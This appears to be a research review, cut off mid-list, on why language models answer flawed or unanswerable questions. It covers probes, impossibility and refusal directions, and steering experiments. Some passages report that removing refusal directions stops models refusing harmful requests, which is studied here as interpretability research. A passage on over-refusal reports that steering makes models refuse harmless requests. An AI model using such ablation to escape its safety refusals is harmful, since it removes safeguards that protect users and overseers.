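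Training models to reason may make them abstain less often. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) assembled *AbstentionBench* from 20 datasets of questions with missing details, false premises and other reasons to abstain. Two reasoning models abstained 24 per cent less on average than the instruction-tuned models they were built from, even in mathematics and science. In one of the two, a longer reasoning budget improved accuracy on solvable problems but left abstention on flawed ones unchanged or made it worse. The written reasoning often expressed uncertainty that was missing from the final answer, as Liu and colleagues also found. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for newer ones.

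### Why models answer anyway

The models may recognise less than the probe results suggest. SelfAware took its answerable and unanswerable questions from different sources, so a probe might detect a philosophical style instead of the lack of an answer. Wagner tested this with a classifier that used no language model, only which words a question contained, and it reached an AUROC of 0.87. Much of the 97.4 per cent in the forum experiment could therefore come from wording.

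In CREPE, questions with and without false premises come from the same forum, and the word-based classifier scored only 0.59. Probes on internal states scored 0.69 to 0.73, and simple difference-of-means directions scored 0.74 to 0.78. The models therefore carry some information about false premises beyond the wording of the question, but far less than the results on SelfAware suggest.

Another explanation is that recognition has no effect at all on abstention. Lavi and colleagues' steering results rule this out, at least for missing information in the two models they tested, because moving the state along the unanswerability direction changed whether the models abstained. The effect could still be weak (a low k in the toy formula for a gate), or the models could need too much evidence before they abstain (a high b). An instruction that lowers b makes a model abstain more on every kind of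 question, while a higher k makes it abstain more selectively.

Wagner gave Llama 3.1 8B 120 sound questions and 120 with false premises. Without special instructions, the model explicitly challenged none of the false premises. When the prompt asked it to point out false assumptions, it challenged 74 per cent of them, but it also challenged 57 per cent of the sound questions, in one case denying that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is an antibiotic. Qwen2.5-7B challenged 76 per cent of false premises and 78 per cent of sound questions, so the instruction made it more critical but no better at distinguishing false premises from sound ones.

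Wagner then used the probe to choose which questions would include the instruction. When the probe selected 35 per cent of the questions, Llama challenged 42 per cent of false premises and 14 per cent of sound questions. When he selected the same share at random, it challenged 26 and 20 per cent. Llama's internal state therefore contained information that the model had not used when following the instruction, and selecting questions with the probe made some of it usable. Many of the challenges were still wrong in substance. When every question included the instruction, an automatic check confirmed a correct challenge for only 47 per cent of the false premises.

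When a passage lacks the needed information, an instruction alone can work more selectively. In Lavi and colleagues' experiment, the instruction raised Llama 3's macro F1 on SQuAD from 59.7 to 75.9, which would not happen if the model had just abstained more on every question. "No route" therefore describes how models treat false premises better than how they treat incomplete passages.

A third explanation looks to training. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that the usual training objectives produce errors even if the training text contains none. An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), had reached a similar conclusion for models that predict text well. The 2025 paper divides plausible strings into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and links generating text to a classification task. Half of the examples in this task are valid strings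 from the training text, and half are random errors. Any language model can act as a classifier here by labelling a string valid if it gives the string a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. It then follows that

rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × rate of misclassification − |V|/|E| − δ.

The term δ is the difference between the total probability the model assigns to strings above the cut-off and their total probability in the training text. It is small if the model is well calibrated in this sense.

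If the classifier labels an error as valid, the model gives that error a probability above the cut-off and will sometimes generate it. If the classifier labels a valid string as an error, the model gives that string too little probability. In a calibrated model, the missing probability must go to other strings below the cut-off. The valid strings there can hold at most |V|/|E| in total, so errors receive the rest.

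Suppose a model must give a person's birthday and the training text gives no information about it. One date is right and 364 are wrong. If the model spreads its probability evenly over the 365 dates, each date falls below the cut-off of 1/364. The classifier therefore rejects every date, including the right one, and misclassifies half of the examples. With δ = 0, the formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7 per cent, the same as for a random guess. A model that always outputs "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but its δ would be close to 1 because the training text rarely contains that reply.

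This argument fits invented facts better than it fits the failures of Liu and colleagues' models. The formula makes errors unavoidable only where valid and invalid strings are hard to tell apart. A model that can distinguish flawed problems from sound ones can have a low misclassification rate, so the formula allows it to make few errors.

The paper's argument about later training and testing applies more directly. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points more on average than "I don't know", and a model that learns to maximise such scores should always guess. The paper proposes stating a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model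 is more than 75 per cent sure.

No guess can earn a point on a flawed problem, but training could still teach a model to guess if almost all the training problems have answers. Kirichenko and colleagues found some evidence for this by testing one family of models, Tülu 3, after successive stages of training. The models abstained less often after reinforcement learning that rewards verifiably correct answers, and the researchers suggest that this reward encourages definite replies. But for questions with missing details, abstention fell most sharply at an earlier stage, when the models learned to imitate example conversations. The researchers suspect that those conversations included too few incomplete questions. If so, the reward for correct answers would explain only part of the problem.

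## Undefined operations, from the curl of a scalar field to Python type errors

Undefined operations offer the cleanest test of whether a model checks a request for validity, because the correct label is certain and a valid request can differ from an invalid one in a single detail. For example, 84 ÷ 0 has no value, but changing one digit gives 84 ÷ 7, which equals 12. In Python, researchers can run an expression and see whether it returns a value or an error. By contrast, people can disagree about whether a request is harmful, and whether a name is familiar depends on what a model has read.

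### Pairs that differ in one detail

Du and Hu built their study on 800 such pairs in mathematics, covering 16 kinds of operation, and 800 in Python, covering eight kinds of error. The mathematical requests without an answer include the logarithm of 5 to base 0, the factorial of −3 and the limit of sin(1/x) as x approaches 0. The Python ones include 'hello' + 5, which adds a number to text, and [1, 2, 3][10], which refers to the eleventh item in a list of three.

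Each invalid request has a valid partner that uses the same operation. An earlier study, Du's *Geometric Deviation as an Unsupervised Pre-Generation Reliability Signal* (2026), pairs the greatest common divisor of 24 and 36 with that of π and √2. It also pairs len([1, 2, 3]), which counts the items in a list, with len(itertools.count()), which applies the same function to an endless sequence.

A language model wrote the prompts for the later study, and scripts removed duplicates and checked the Python expressions. Except for computations that never finish, the valid expressions returned values and the invalid ones raised the intended errors. Prompt length alone separates valid from invalid requests with an AUC of 0.498, no better than guessing. Du and Hu left out 0⁰, which has a value under standard conventions, and questions whose answer is merely unknown. The earlier study had included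 a few such questions, such as 17 multiplied by the current number of moons of Jupiter, whose answer depends on astronomy rather than a formal rule.

### How often models answer anyway

In *Large Language Models Struggle with Unreasonability in Math Problems*, Ma, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on 1,129 flawed mathematics problems, each paired with the sound problem it came from. In one flawed problem, Zaid earns $6,000, spends two thirds of it on rent, donates three quarters of the rest and gives $700 to his daughter, which leaves him with −$200. In the original, he donates one quarter and keeps $800. A language model graded the replies to flawed problems, giving full marks for identifying and explaining the flaw and half marks for a vague or partial explanation.

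| Model | Accuracy on sound problems (%) | Score on flawed problems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.4 | 21.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 89.4 | 26.7 |
| GPT-4o | 86.3 | 60.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.9 | 81.5 |
| Grok-3-Reasoning | 94.2 | 89.1 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which specialises in mathematics, solved slightly more of the sound problems than GPT-4o but scored less than half as much on the flawed ones, so skill at solving problems does not guarantee skill at checking them. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B already had much of the ability to find flaws, since a short instruction to solve the problems "with criticism" raised its score from 43.6 to 66.9 per cent, while its accuracy on sound problems fell by only 1.4 points.

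This benchmark covers more than undefined operations. The subtraction that gives −200 is valid, and the result is absurd only because of the story. An earlier version of the work, *Large Language Models Are Unconscious of Unreasonability in Math Problems* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2024), lists division by zero as an example of an "incorrect assumption", a type that makes up 38.4 per cent of the later benchmark.

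Somewhat newer models have also struggled. The Decoder's *New math benchmark reveals AI models confidently solve problems that have no solution* describes a test with 99 deliberately flawed problems, on which no model reached 50 per cent. GLM-5 came closest, ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Larger models solved more of the sound problems but were not comparably better at finding flaws. Developers have since released stronger models, so these scores do not show how well the best current models perform.

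The best figures for plain undefined operations come from the unsteered replies in Du and Hu's experiments. Four models with 4 to 14 billion parameters pointed out the problem in 184 of 386 replies, or 48 per cent. Because these models act on the invalidity only some of the time, they are good subjects for separating recognition from routing.

### A direction for impossibility

Du and Hu looked for recognition in 11 instruction-tuned models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. For each model and each set of pairs, they followed five steps:

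1. Record the state **h** at the last token of every prompt, at one chosen layer, and reserve half of the prompts for testing.
2. Using only valid training prompts, find the 100 perpendicular directions **v**₁, …, **v**₁₀₀ along which the states vary most. (The standard method for this is principal component analysis.)
3. Remove these directions from every state, which leaves **r** = **h** − Σ (**h** · **v**ᵢ) **v**ᵢ.
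4. Subtract the average **r** of the valid training prompts from that of the invalid ones, and scale the difference to length 1. The result is the impossibility direction.
5. Score each test prompt by the cosine between its **r** and this direction, and compute the AUC. Repeat with five random splits and average the results.

The second and third steps deal with variation unrelated to validity. A question about a matrix produces a very different state from one about a square root, whether or not either has an answer, and such differences can obscure a weaker signal.

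The AUC averaged 0.939 across the 22 combinations of model and dataset, ranging from 0.841 for SmolLM2-1.7B on Python to 0.993 for Qwen3-32B on mathematics. Removing the 100 directions matters less than Du and Hu suggest, because the mean was still 0.907 without this step. In three of the four cases they examined, a trained linear classifier did at least as well on the complete states as on the reduced ones.

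This signal does not require instruction tuning. In six base models, the mean AUC on mathematics was 0.977 and the lowest was 0.944. Pretraining on ordinary text therefore seems to be enough for a model to detect many invalid requests, much as it is for harmful ones.

The direction separated invalid from valid questions with an AUC of 0.96, but hard from easy valid questions with an AUC of only 0.61. This suggests that it does not detect invalid questions merely because they resemble hard ones. Du and Hu apparently also applied the direction from mathematics to Python and the reverse, which lowered the AUC by 0.080 on average. They take this drop as evidence against one general axis of unanswerability, but the AUC would still be about 0.86, so the two domains seem to share much of the signal.

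These controls don't include a classifier that uses only the words of each prompt. In Wagner's study of unanswerable questions, such a classifier reached 0.87 without access to a model. Some invalid operations are just as easy to identify from their wording.

### Why validity lies in a combination

In Python, len('abc') returns 3, the number of letters in the text, and abs(5) returns 5, the absolute value of the number. Swapping the arguments gives len(5) and abs('abc'), which both raise a type error. Each function and each argument appears in one valid expression and one invalid one, so neither the function nor the argument alone is enough to tell whether an expression is valid.

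Suppose a classifier gives every function a score u and every argument a score v, and adds them. Then

[u(len) + v('abc')] + [u(abs) + v(5)] = [u(len) + v(5)] + [u(abs) + v('abc')].

The left side is the total score of the valid expressions, and the right side is the total score of the invalid ones. To separate them, the classifier would have to score both invalid expressions above some cut-off and both valid ones below it, which would make the right side larger. No choice of word scores can do this, because the two sides are always equal. The AUC on these four expressions is exactly 0.5. When two pairs of numbers have the same total, one pair lies between the two numbers of the other, so an invalid expression outscores a valid one in two of the four comparisons.

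The curl has the same structure. In a first course on vector calculus, the curl is defined only for vector fields and the gradient only for scalar fields. To detect a mismatch, a transformer has to combine information about the operator and the operand, for instance through an attention head, and then respond to the combination. A linear probe on a later layer can still detect the mismatch because the network has already combined the two. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* reports a coherence signal that grows from layer to layer, which is consistent with this account.

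Du and Hu's results for individual categories suggest that models find combinations harder. The table gives AUCs for eight instruction-tuned models:

| Kind of request | Example | Mean AUC | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common divisor with an irrational number | gcd(6, π) | 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Division by zero | 84 ÷ 0 | 0.99 | 0.97, 1.00 |
| Python: division by zero | 1 / 0 | 0.99 | 0.98, 1.00 |
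| Python: wrong type | 'hello' + 5 | 0.89 | 0.84, 0.96 |
| Python: missing item | [1, 2, 3][10] | 0.83 | 0.58, 0.98 |
| Python: method that the object lacks | (5).append(1) | 0.77 | 0.63, 0.89 |
| Trigonometric function at an undefined point | tan(π/2) | 0.77 | 0.67, 0.87 |
| Inverse of a singular matrix | rows (2, 4) and (1, 2) | 0.77 | 0.55, 0.96 |

In the first three rows, one symbol is almost enough to show that the operation is undefined. In the last row, none of the matrix's four numbers is unusual, so a model has to calculate that 2 × 2 − 4 × 1 = 0 to find that the matrix has no inverse.

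Du and Hu open their paper with two requests, cot(−540°) and (1).startswith("1"), that models answer despite a signal of impossibility. Each belongs to one of the three categories with the lowest mean AUC, so a wrong answer could come from the model failing to recognize the impossibility instead of from failed routing. The case for failed routing is stronger for division by zero, where recognition is nearly perfect.

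A model might also have a separate detector for each rule instead of one general check. Grammar is a similar case, because an ungrammatical sentence usually combines words that are acceptable by themselves. In *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, Hardy and Padó (2026) tested six models on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, covering 13 areas of grammar. They found the sparse autoencoder features that were more active on the ungrammatical sentences and switched them off. If these features detect violations, switching them off should make ungrammatical sentences more probable without changing the probability of grammatical ones.

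The first prediction usually held, but the other two often failed. All three held with statistical significance in only one area of grammar, in GPT-2, and no single feature worked for every area. The models still assigned the grammatical sentence a higher probability in 74 to 80 per cent of pairs. They can apparently penalise a violation without a dedicated detector, although one may exist that the autoencoders failed to isolate.

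*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) provides older evidence of a more general detector for programming errors. The team trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Some features track type signatures in code, which specify what kind of input a function accepts, and another is known as the code-error feature. A forum post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, praises the code-error feature but warns against naming features after the examples that activate them most, because most of a feature's activity may have little to do with its name. Templeton and colleagues also caution against reading too much into a feature's existence. A feature that responds to faulty code could help a model discuss bugs without controlling whether it answers a question about len(5).

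### From recognition to the reply

Du and Hu tested whether the impossibility signal resembles the signal behind refusals of harmful requests. They computed a safety-refusal direction for each model from 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts. Its cosine similarity with the impossibility direction averaged 0.087 and ranged from 0.020 to 0.130.

These low values depend on removing the 100 directions along which valid questions vary most. The average cosine for complete states was 0.240. It reached 0.531 on mathematics and 0.781 on Python in Gemma 3 4B, but no other model exceeded 0.28. Du and Hu attribute an average of 81 per cent of this overlap to the removed directions, which they believe encode topic and format.

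That explanation is plausible, but the model's later layers use the full state, so the removed part could still affect the reply. The safety-refusal direction also separated valid from invalid mathematics with an average AUC of 0.834.

For invalid requests in mathematics and Python, Du and Hu subtracted the model's average state before replies that gave an answer from its average state before replies that pointed out the problem. The resulting behavioural direction had an average cosine of 0.40 with the impossibility direction across six combinations of model and dataset (range 0.16 to 0.59), and an average of 0.08 with the safety-refusal direction. Each behavioural direction comes from about 50 replies, so the individual values are uncertain. For Mistral-7B on Python, the 95 per cent interval runs from −0.04 to 0.32.

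Du and Hu conclude that failed routing explains wrong answers better than missing recognition does. The positive cosine of 0.40 complicates this, because it means the impossibility signal was stronger, on average, when the model went on to point out the problem. In the toy gate, weak routing (a small k) and weak recognition (a low p) both seem to contribute. Comparing cases within each category would help separate the two, since a model that flags every division by zero and misses every singular matrix would produce the same pattern.

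None of the 50 invalid requests in each combination led to a plain refusal such as "I cannot answer". Du and Hu see this as further evidence that recognition that a request is invalid does not reach the mechanism for refusing. But a plain refusal would be a poor reply to 84 ÷ 0, because "undefined" is correct and short, and every prompt began with an instruction to answer concisely.

An example from *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) shows how hard such replies are to classify. The problem asks what number Remmy should multiply 10 by instead of dividing it by 0. Llama 3.1 8B explained that zero has no reciprocal and concluded that the answer is undefined. One probe correctly classified the problem as unsolvable, and another correctly predicted that the model would say so. The paper counts this reply as an abstention but also records "undefined" as the model's predicted answer.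 The competition account treats the reply as an answer that beat the alternatives.

### Steering towards and away from impossibility

To test whether the impossibility direction affects replies, Du and Hu added it to the states of four models, or subtracted it, at every step of generation. They used pushes of 5, 10, 20 and 40 times the standard deviation of the states along the direction. They counted only the requests that the unsteered model had handled correctly in the relevant sense, either by answering a valid request or by flagging an invalid one. From the share of these replies that switched, they subtracted the share that switched under an equally large random push. The table gives the largest difference at any strength, in percentage points:

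| Model | Mathematics: valid request flagged | Mathematics: invalid request answered | Python: valid request flagged | Python: invalid request answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 33 | 38 | 35 | 44 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 17 | 48 | 35 | 40 |
| Qwen3-14B | 7 | 21 | 37 | 52 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20 | 42 | 22 | 24 |

Ten of the 16 effects lie between 33 and 52 points, but only Mistral-7B reaches that range in every column. Qwen3-14B has both the largest effect and the smallest. The samples are also small, and the 52-point effect is a net change in 12 of 23 replies.

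The effect increased most clearly with strength for Mistral-7B on valid Python requests, at 2.1, 2.1, 12.5 and 35.4 points across the four strengths. On valid mathematics requests, it rose to 32.7 points at the third strength and fell to zero at the fourth, where 92 per cent of the replies were broken text. At the third strength, 32 to 46 per cent of the other models' replies were broken, compared with 9.5 per cent of Mistral-7B's.

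These pushes are large compared with the usual difference between valid and invalid requests. If the scores of the two groups form bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.939 puts their averages about 2.2 standard deviations apart. Even the smallest push, at 5, would exceed that gap, and the models received it at every token. The experiment shows that the direction can influence replies, but it is weaker evidence that the direction controls them in normal use.

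The labels add some uncertainty. Du and Hu used a language model to help classify the replies under written rules, and the first author reviewed only the uncertain ones. An earlier, keyword-based method counted replies such as "The result is 20. However, indexing out of range raises IndexError" as flagging the request. Under the stricter rules, 17 of 24 effects shrank, including some on questions about passages, and the largest effect on mathematics or Python fell from 100 points to 52.

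It is also unclear whether the direction meets the fourth condition for a gate, that the same state works across many contents. Du and Hu computed each direction from all the categories in its dataset. They did not test whether a direction computed only from division and roots would make a model reject a valid matrix inverse, and they do not claim that steering carries over to other kinds of question.

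They also did not test mixture-of-experts models or explicit reasoning modes. Leaving out reasoning modes matters because Liu and colleagues found that reasoning models can recognise a flawed question and still fail to abstain.

### An experiment on the curl

None of Du and Hu's 24 categories involves vector calculus, and no published study appears to have examined a model's internal states on requests for the curl of a scalar field. Researchers could do so with groups of four requests built like the example with len and abs:

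| | x² + y² + z² | (−y, x, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (2x, 2y, 2z) | No value |
| Curl | No value | (0, 0, 2) |

Each operator and each field appears once in a valid request and once in an invalid one. Within each group, a classifier that adds up word scores must therefore have an AUC of 0.5, and the brackets around a vector field alone cannot indicate whether a request is valid. A script could produce hundreds of such groups from simple polynomials. Fluid mechanics defines the gradient of a vector field as a matrix, so every prompt should mention a first course on vector calculus, but without stating the rule.

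Some of the additional valid requests should have an answer of zero, such as the curl of (yz, xz, xy), so that zero does not indicate an invalid request. Others should ask for the curl of the gradient of x² + y² + z², which is valid but contains nearly all the words of the invalid request. A third group should be valid but laborious to compute, to separate invalidity from difficulty.

Researchers would first check that the model can compute simple curls and has learned that curl needs a vector field. If it hasn't learned this rule, its wrong answers are not evidence about routing. Ma and colleagues took a similar precaution with a second score, which counts only the flawed problems whose sound version the model can solve.

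An invented operation would show whether the model applies a rule or repeats a familiar sentence. The prompt could define the "twirl" of a vector field (P, Q, R) as (∂Q/∂z, ∂R/∂x, ∂P/∂y). The twirl of (−y, x, 0) is then (0, 0, −1), and x² + y² + z² has no twirl because it is a scalar field. No textbook contains that fact, so the model could not have memorised it. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* includes generalisation to new rule systems and a causal role in the model's judgement among its criteria for calling such a signal a concept.

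To measure recognition, researchers would compute an impossibility direction from arithmetic, root and Python requests only, then use it to score the model's state on curl requests just before the reply. To test control, they would copy the component along this direction from one request's state into another's while the model reads the prompt, and change nothing else. If the direction controls the gate, the component from len('abc'), which is valid, should open the gate for an invalid curl, and the component from len(5), which raises a type error, should close it for a valid curl.

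The criteria that Hardy and Padó used for grammar also apply here. Opening the gate should change the replies to invalid requests, leave replies to valid ones unchanged, and have a larger effect than a random change of the same size. Raters should classify each reply as a whole without knowing which intervention produced it, and should have a separate category for replies that correct the request and then answer a related question. The experiment would need about 62 requests in each condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in declined requests from 10 to 30 per cent. It should test a reasoning model with its reasoning switched on and off.

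The three accounts of declining predict different results:

| Test | Separate gate | Competition | Failure of retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score the curl requests along the direction from other operations | Invalid curls score higher than valid ones, however hard | Little separation, unless the direction reflects the word "undefined" | Invalid curls and hard valid ones both score high |
| Ask for a laborious but valid curl | The model attempts it | The model attempts it | The model declines more often |
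| Ask for the twirl of x² + y² + z² | The model declines | The model gives some value | The model declines, because the formula yields nothing |
| Copy the component from len('abc') into the request for the curl of x² + y² + z² | The model gives a value, such as 0 | The model still replies "undefined" if it did so before | The model gives a value if the component registers successful retrieval |
| Copy the component from len(5) into the request for the curl of (−y, x, 0) | The model declines | The model still answers (0, 0, 2) | The model still answers, unless the component registers failed retrieval |

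The wording of the replies would be a further check in the last two tests. If a model responds to a question about the curl with "TypeError" or "3", the copied component carried words or an answer from the Python request. A gate should carry neither. The model should therefore object in vector calculus terms when the gate closes and give a vector or a zero when it opens.

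## Whether there is one gate or several

A chat model has several ways to detect that it should not simply answer. Wagner found that a model's confidence in an answer is largely separate from its signal of whether the question can be answered, and Du and Hu measured an average cosine similarity of only 0.087 between the impossibility direction and the safety-refusal direction. But several detectors could control a single gate, so the number of gates depends on what happens after detection.

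### Three arrangements

A model could have a single gate with many inputs, where signals for harm, an unknown name and an invalid operation add up in one state that determines whether the model answers. It could instead have a separate gate for each kind of request, each with its own threshold and way of declining. Or it could have a separate detector for each kind of request, each of which determines independently whether the model declines, and a shared last stage that only produces the refusal.

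A single gate and a shared last stage differ most clearly when the evidence is weak. Suppose a request adds 2.5 to the harm score and 2.5 to the unknown-name score, and the toy gate has k = 2 and b = 7.8. A single gate receives the total of 5, so g is 0.90 and the model declines. If each detector decides separately and they share only the last stage, g is 0.06 for each, and neither sends a refusal signal to the last stage.

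| Experiment | Single gate | Separate gates | Shared last stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure the angle between the directions for two kinds of refusal | Small from the gate onwards | Large in every layer | Large at first, small in the last layers |
| Add one kind's direction to ordinary requests | The model declines | The model declines | The model declines |
| Remove one kind's direction while the model reads another kind of request | The model answers, if the direction includes the gate | No effect | An effect only in the last layers |
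| Count the features that both kinds activate | Many from the gate onwards | Few | Few at first, many in the last layers |

Adding a direction is the most common experiment, but it is less informative than removing one because it cannot distinguish the three arrangements. Even with separate gates, adding the harm direction to a request for a recipe would close the harm gate and make the model refuse.

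### Eleven kinds of refusal

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 categories of request in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen-7B-Chat. Six categories concern safety or content policy, including hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Four others cover requests for abilities the model lacks, questions that treat it as a person, incomplete requests and indeterminate requests. The last contains harmless requests that sound harmful. No category is devoted to undefined operations or invented names.

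For each category, the researchers averaged the model's states just before the reply over 32 requests that it should decline, and subtracted the average for 32 ordinary requests. The resulting directions in Gemma differ widely:

| Pair of categories | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Help with crimes, hate speech | 0.92 |
| Indeterminate requests, unsupported abilities | 0.80 |
| General safety, unsupported abilities | 0.30 |
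| General safety, incomplete requests | 0.13 |
| Harmless requests that sound harmful, incomplete requests | −0.06 |

Sampling error doesn't explain these differences, because directions from different samples of the same category had average cosines of 0.97 to 0.99. The categories form two groups, one for safety and content policy and one for missing abilities and missing information.

Typical cosines were between 0.4 and 0.6, but a cosine near 0.5 is not evidence of a shared refusal component, because ten of the 11 directions start from the same pool of ordinary requests. Suppose the averages for ordinary, harmful and incomplete requests lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle, so that harmful and incomplete requests are no closer to each other than to ordinary ones. The lines from the ordinary corner to the other two still meet at 60 degrees, which gives a cosine of 0.5. The values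 of 0.92 and 0.13 are more informative because they are far from 0.5.

Despite these angles, steering along any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect at the highest strength. Each made Gemma refuse at least 92 per cent of the requests it should refuse and at least 93 per cent of the harmless ones. Because Gemma was refusing almost everything, there was little room for the directions to differ. At a lower strength they did differ, with the share of harmless requests refused ranging from 38 per cent for three of the directions to 82 per cent for the one from professional advice.

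The trade-off between refusing harmful and harmless requests was still similar across directions, once some were given a stronger push. Six directions each had a strength at which Gemma refused 65 to 71 per cent of harmless requests and 95 to 100 per cent of harmful ones. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions act like one control knob. But every direction could also cause refusals if there were separate gates, so this result does not establish a single gate.

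The directions had a clearer effect on how the models refused. When the researchers steered along the direction for incomplete requests, a typical reply was that the model couldn't understand the user and needed more context. Steering along the direction for questions that treat the model as a person made Gemma cite its own limitations in all 25 replies tested, but in Llama it most often produced refusals on safety grounds.

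### Removing a direction and counting shared features

Joad and colleagues also removed a single direction, derived from harmful requests, while Gemma responded to prompts it had previously refused or declined. Gemma then refused at most 15 per cent of the requests in each of the six safety categories, but it still declined 34 to 45 per cent in the four categories for missing abilities and missing information. These results fit neither completely separate gates, which would have left those four categories unaffected, nor a single gate that the direction fully captured, which would have opened for them too.

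Some of the remaining refusals may not need a gate. If a user asks for a transcript of a recording that isn't attached, a model that tries to help may still have to say it has no recording. The automatic classifier in the study counted some requests for clarification as refusals even though human raters disagreed about them.

How much the categories share also depends on the model. On another set of prompts, a direction built from 32 selected harmful requests stopped 96 per cent of Gemma's safety and content-policy refusals but only 25 per cent of its other refusals. In Qwen-7B the figures were 92 and 76 per cent. In Gemma, a direction built from a different sample of the same source stopped only 2.5 per cent of the safety and content-policy refusals, even though these were its own kind. So when a direction fails to stop another kind of refusal, it may just be a poor direction.

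To explain the similar effects of steering, Joad and colleagues looked for shared sparse autoencoder features in three layers of Gemma. For each of the 11 categories, they ranked 16,384 features by how much more often they were active on refused harmful requests than on answered harmless ones, and kept the top 1,000. They report that between 878 and 893 features, depending on the layer, appear on all 11 lists. These counts cannot be right, because any feature on all 11 lists must also be shared by every pair of lists, and some pairs in their own comparisons share as few as 731 features. At most 787, 767 and 731 features can appear on all 11 lists in the three layers.

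Even this overlap may be inflated. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) reports that an autoencoder of this size for layer 20 activates only about 91 features on a typical token. A list of 1,000 could therefore include many features that were active in neither group of requests. Those features would tie, and if the sorting program broke ties in a fixed order, it would put the same inactive features on every list.

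Steering with much smaller sets of features gives better evidence. Pushing Gemma along the average of a category's top ten features made it refuse 71 to 100 per cent of harmful requests, depending on the category, while random features had much weaker effects. Some of the top features recur across categories. A language model used to label the features called one of these "Commissioned public-harm communications" on the combined data and "Unsupported modality request" on requests for missing abilities. Others belong to a long tail of features for particular subjects or styles, such as transcribing audio, predicting exact dates or replying "I don't understand". Each direction combines the common features with some of its own, which would explain why the directions have similar effects but produce different wording.

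### Two closer comparisons

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of the common starting point by giving each kind of refusal its own matched controls. The researchers built 213 sets of four requests from templates such as "How can I find the phone number for [target]?" In each set, one request names something invented, another names something real but sensitive, and each of these two has a similar counterpart that the model should answer.

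In six models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal were most alike at a layer between a quarter and half of the way through the network, where their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79. Features specific to each kind became prominent later. Son and colleagues describe this as committing to refuse and then specifying the reason. That order would favour a single gate over a shared last stage.

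However, the requests come from subjects such as personal data and cybersecurity abuse. A question about an invented person's phone number may look like both an invasion of privacy and a question about an unknown person. The probe results support this concern. A probe trained on safety refusals separated requests about invented things from their controls with 80 to 86 per cent accuracy, about as well as it did on safety refusals. A probe trained on requests about invented things was only 58 to 63 per cent accurate on safety refusals. This difference would arise if requests about invented things carried both a harm signal and a signal of unfamiliarity. Harmless questions about invented people, such as which sport Michael Batkin plays, would be a cleaner test.

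Khindkar and Povarova compared harmful requests with questions about the model's own instructions, such as "What is your system prompt?", in Gemma 2 9B. At layer 20, the directions for the two kinds of request had a cosine similarity of 0.25. Switching off the 250 features most associated with harmful requests reduced refusals of those requests from 100 to 55 per cent, but the model still refused all the questions about its instructions. Switching off the 250 features for those questions reduced refusals of them to 35 per cent, but the model still refused 95 per cent of harmful requests.

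This is good evidence for separate detectors, although each test used only 10 to 20 prompts, and the second intervention mostly replaced formal refusals with evasive answers. Khindkar and Povarova conclude that the model has two distinct circuits, but their results at layer 31 fit a shared last stage better. Switching off the features for harmful requests at that layer also made the model more compliant with questions about its instructions, by 0.65 points on a scale from 0 to 5. The size of this effect is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.05 to 1.35.

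### A cone of refusal directions

Even for harmful requests, more than one direction can control refusal. Arditi and colleagues found a single direction that does so. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used optimisation to find others that increase refusal when added and reduce it when removed. Removing them leaves replies to harmless requests largely unchanged.

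They found cones of such directions. A cone here contains every direction you can get by adding non-negative multiples of a few basic directions. Two perpendicular basic directions give the quarter of the plane between them. Three perpendicular ones are like the edges that meet at the corner of a room, and the cone contains every direction from that corner into the room. The direction halfway between two of these edges has a cosine of about 0.71 with each. Subtracting one edge from another gives a direction outside the cone, because one of the multiples is negative.

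The researchers found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. They sampled 256 directions from each cone and measured how much removing each one reduced refusal. The weakest samples became less effective as the number of dimensions grew, especially in the smaller Qwen models. In Gemma 2 2B, the benefit of extra dimensions levelled off at four.

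Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, asked instead how many dimensions reliable control requires. They define the steering dimensionality of a behaviour as the smallest number of directions that can reliably induce and suppress it, beyond which more directions add little. For safety refusals in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.1 8B, this number was one, and several different directions worked about equally well. This is compatible with a five-dimensional cone, since one direction can be enough even if many others would also work.

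Wang and colleagues also tested refusals that follow from an instruction to refuse everything. Removing even five dimensions had little effect on these refusals in Llama and damaged the text Qwen produced. Removing the directions for safety refusals also did little to stop them, which suggests that the two kinds of refusal do not share a gate.

The comparison is uneven, though, because the researchers derived the safety directions from harmful and harmless requests, but the others from the end of completed replies that refused or complied. A state at that point may show that the model has already refused rather than that it is about to. The study also covers only two small models and does not include unknown names or undefined operations.

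### What a low cosine shows

Researchers sometimes infer from a low cosine between two directions that separate mechanisms produce the two behaviours. The inference needs four premises:

1. Each direction represents what the model uses to make that decision.
2. The cosine is low compared with a suitable baseline.
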